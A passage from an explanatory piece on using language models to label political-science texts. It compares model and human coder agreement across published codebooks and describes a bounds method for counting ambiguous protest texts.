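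This differs from the protest example, in which a model that was wrong on only 5% of texts made the estimate more precise. If that model had been wrong on 20%, with as many false alarms as missed protests, the margin after the simple correction would have been ±2.9 points, wider than the ±2.5 from human labels alone. Many of the datasets were also small, so once people had labeled 1,000 texts, there were few others for the model to label. A good model should help more when a researcher has a thousand human labels and a million texts.

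### Do people agree any better?

Baumann and colleagues removed texts on which the annotators disagreed and treated the remaining human labels as correct. *Observational Equivalence of LLM and Human Annotation* questions that assumption. Its three authors, all PhD students trained in political science, took one yes-or-no category from each of 14 published studies and independently labelled 100 texts for each category. Thirteen models, from Mistral-7B to GPT-5.5, labelled the same texts with the same codebooks.

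In the seven studies where the three people agreed most, their average Krippendorff's alpha was 0.61, and every model except Mistral-7B had an alpha with them of between 0.47 and 0.64. In the other seven, the people's alpha was 0.28, and the same models scored between 0.29 and 0.44. The models also had more trouble with texts that people disagreed about. In the first group of studies, the models matched a given person's label 89% of the time when the other two people agreed with each other, and 66% of the time when those two disagreed.

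The researchers conclude that when a model disagrees with a human label, the cause is often an ambiguous text or rule rather than a mistake by the model. This is a useful reason not to treat every human label as correct. It is weaker evidence that models follow codebooks, because most of these codebooks were reconstructed from the published articles and may lack exclusions that the original coders used. People and models can agree without following the original study's rules if both fall back on the everyday meaning of a category.

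Reconstructed codebooks also make it easier for models to match the level of agreement among human coders. The three coders had no training and did not discuss difficult cases, and the researchers acknowledge that a trained team would probably agree more. When the researchers rewrote one codebook with clearer definitions and exclusions, agreement among the coders rose from about 0.27 to 0.64. The coders had already labelled the same texts once, so familiarity may have helped. But most of the recent models also agreed with the coders more, which suggests the new wording mattered. Mistral-7B and Qwen2.5-7B did worse with the rewritten codebook.

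The researchers repeated the comparison with three detailed codebooks that other people had written, including BFRS. On 100 BFRS reports, agreement with the original labels was 0.64 for GPT-5.5 and 0.67 for Claude Opus 4.6, while the three PhD students averaged 0.46. Recent models can evidently reproduce a dataset's labels from its codebook better than educated but untrained people can. This answers much of the objection about reconstructed codebooks with respect to agreement. It leaves open whether the models adhere to the codebooks, since the researchers did not alter the definitions or hide the label names.

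Nor does agreement guarantee a correct count, since people and models can share a mistake. In the protest example, the paper's own proposal for ambiguous texts would do better, if someone noticed that the codebook was silent about violence. Instead of forcing a label on each ambiguous text, the researcher calculates the share of protests twice, first counting none of these texts and then counting all of them:

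lowest share = (clear protests) / N = 20%

highest share = (clear protests + ambiguous texts) / N = 25%

The range accurately reflects what the codebook leaves undecided, and it contains the right answer. To avoid reading every text, the researchers use disagreement between models to estimate which texts are ambiguous, and people check a random subset. If every model counted violent events as protests, the models would not disagree about them, so only the people checking that subset could discover the problem.
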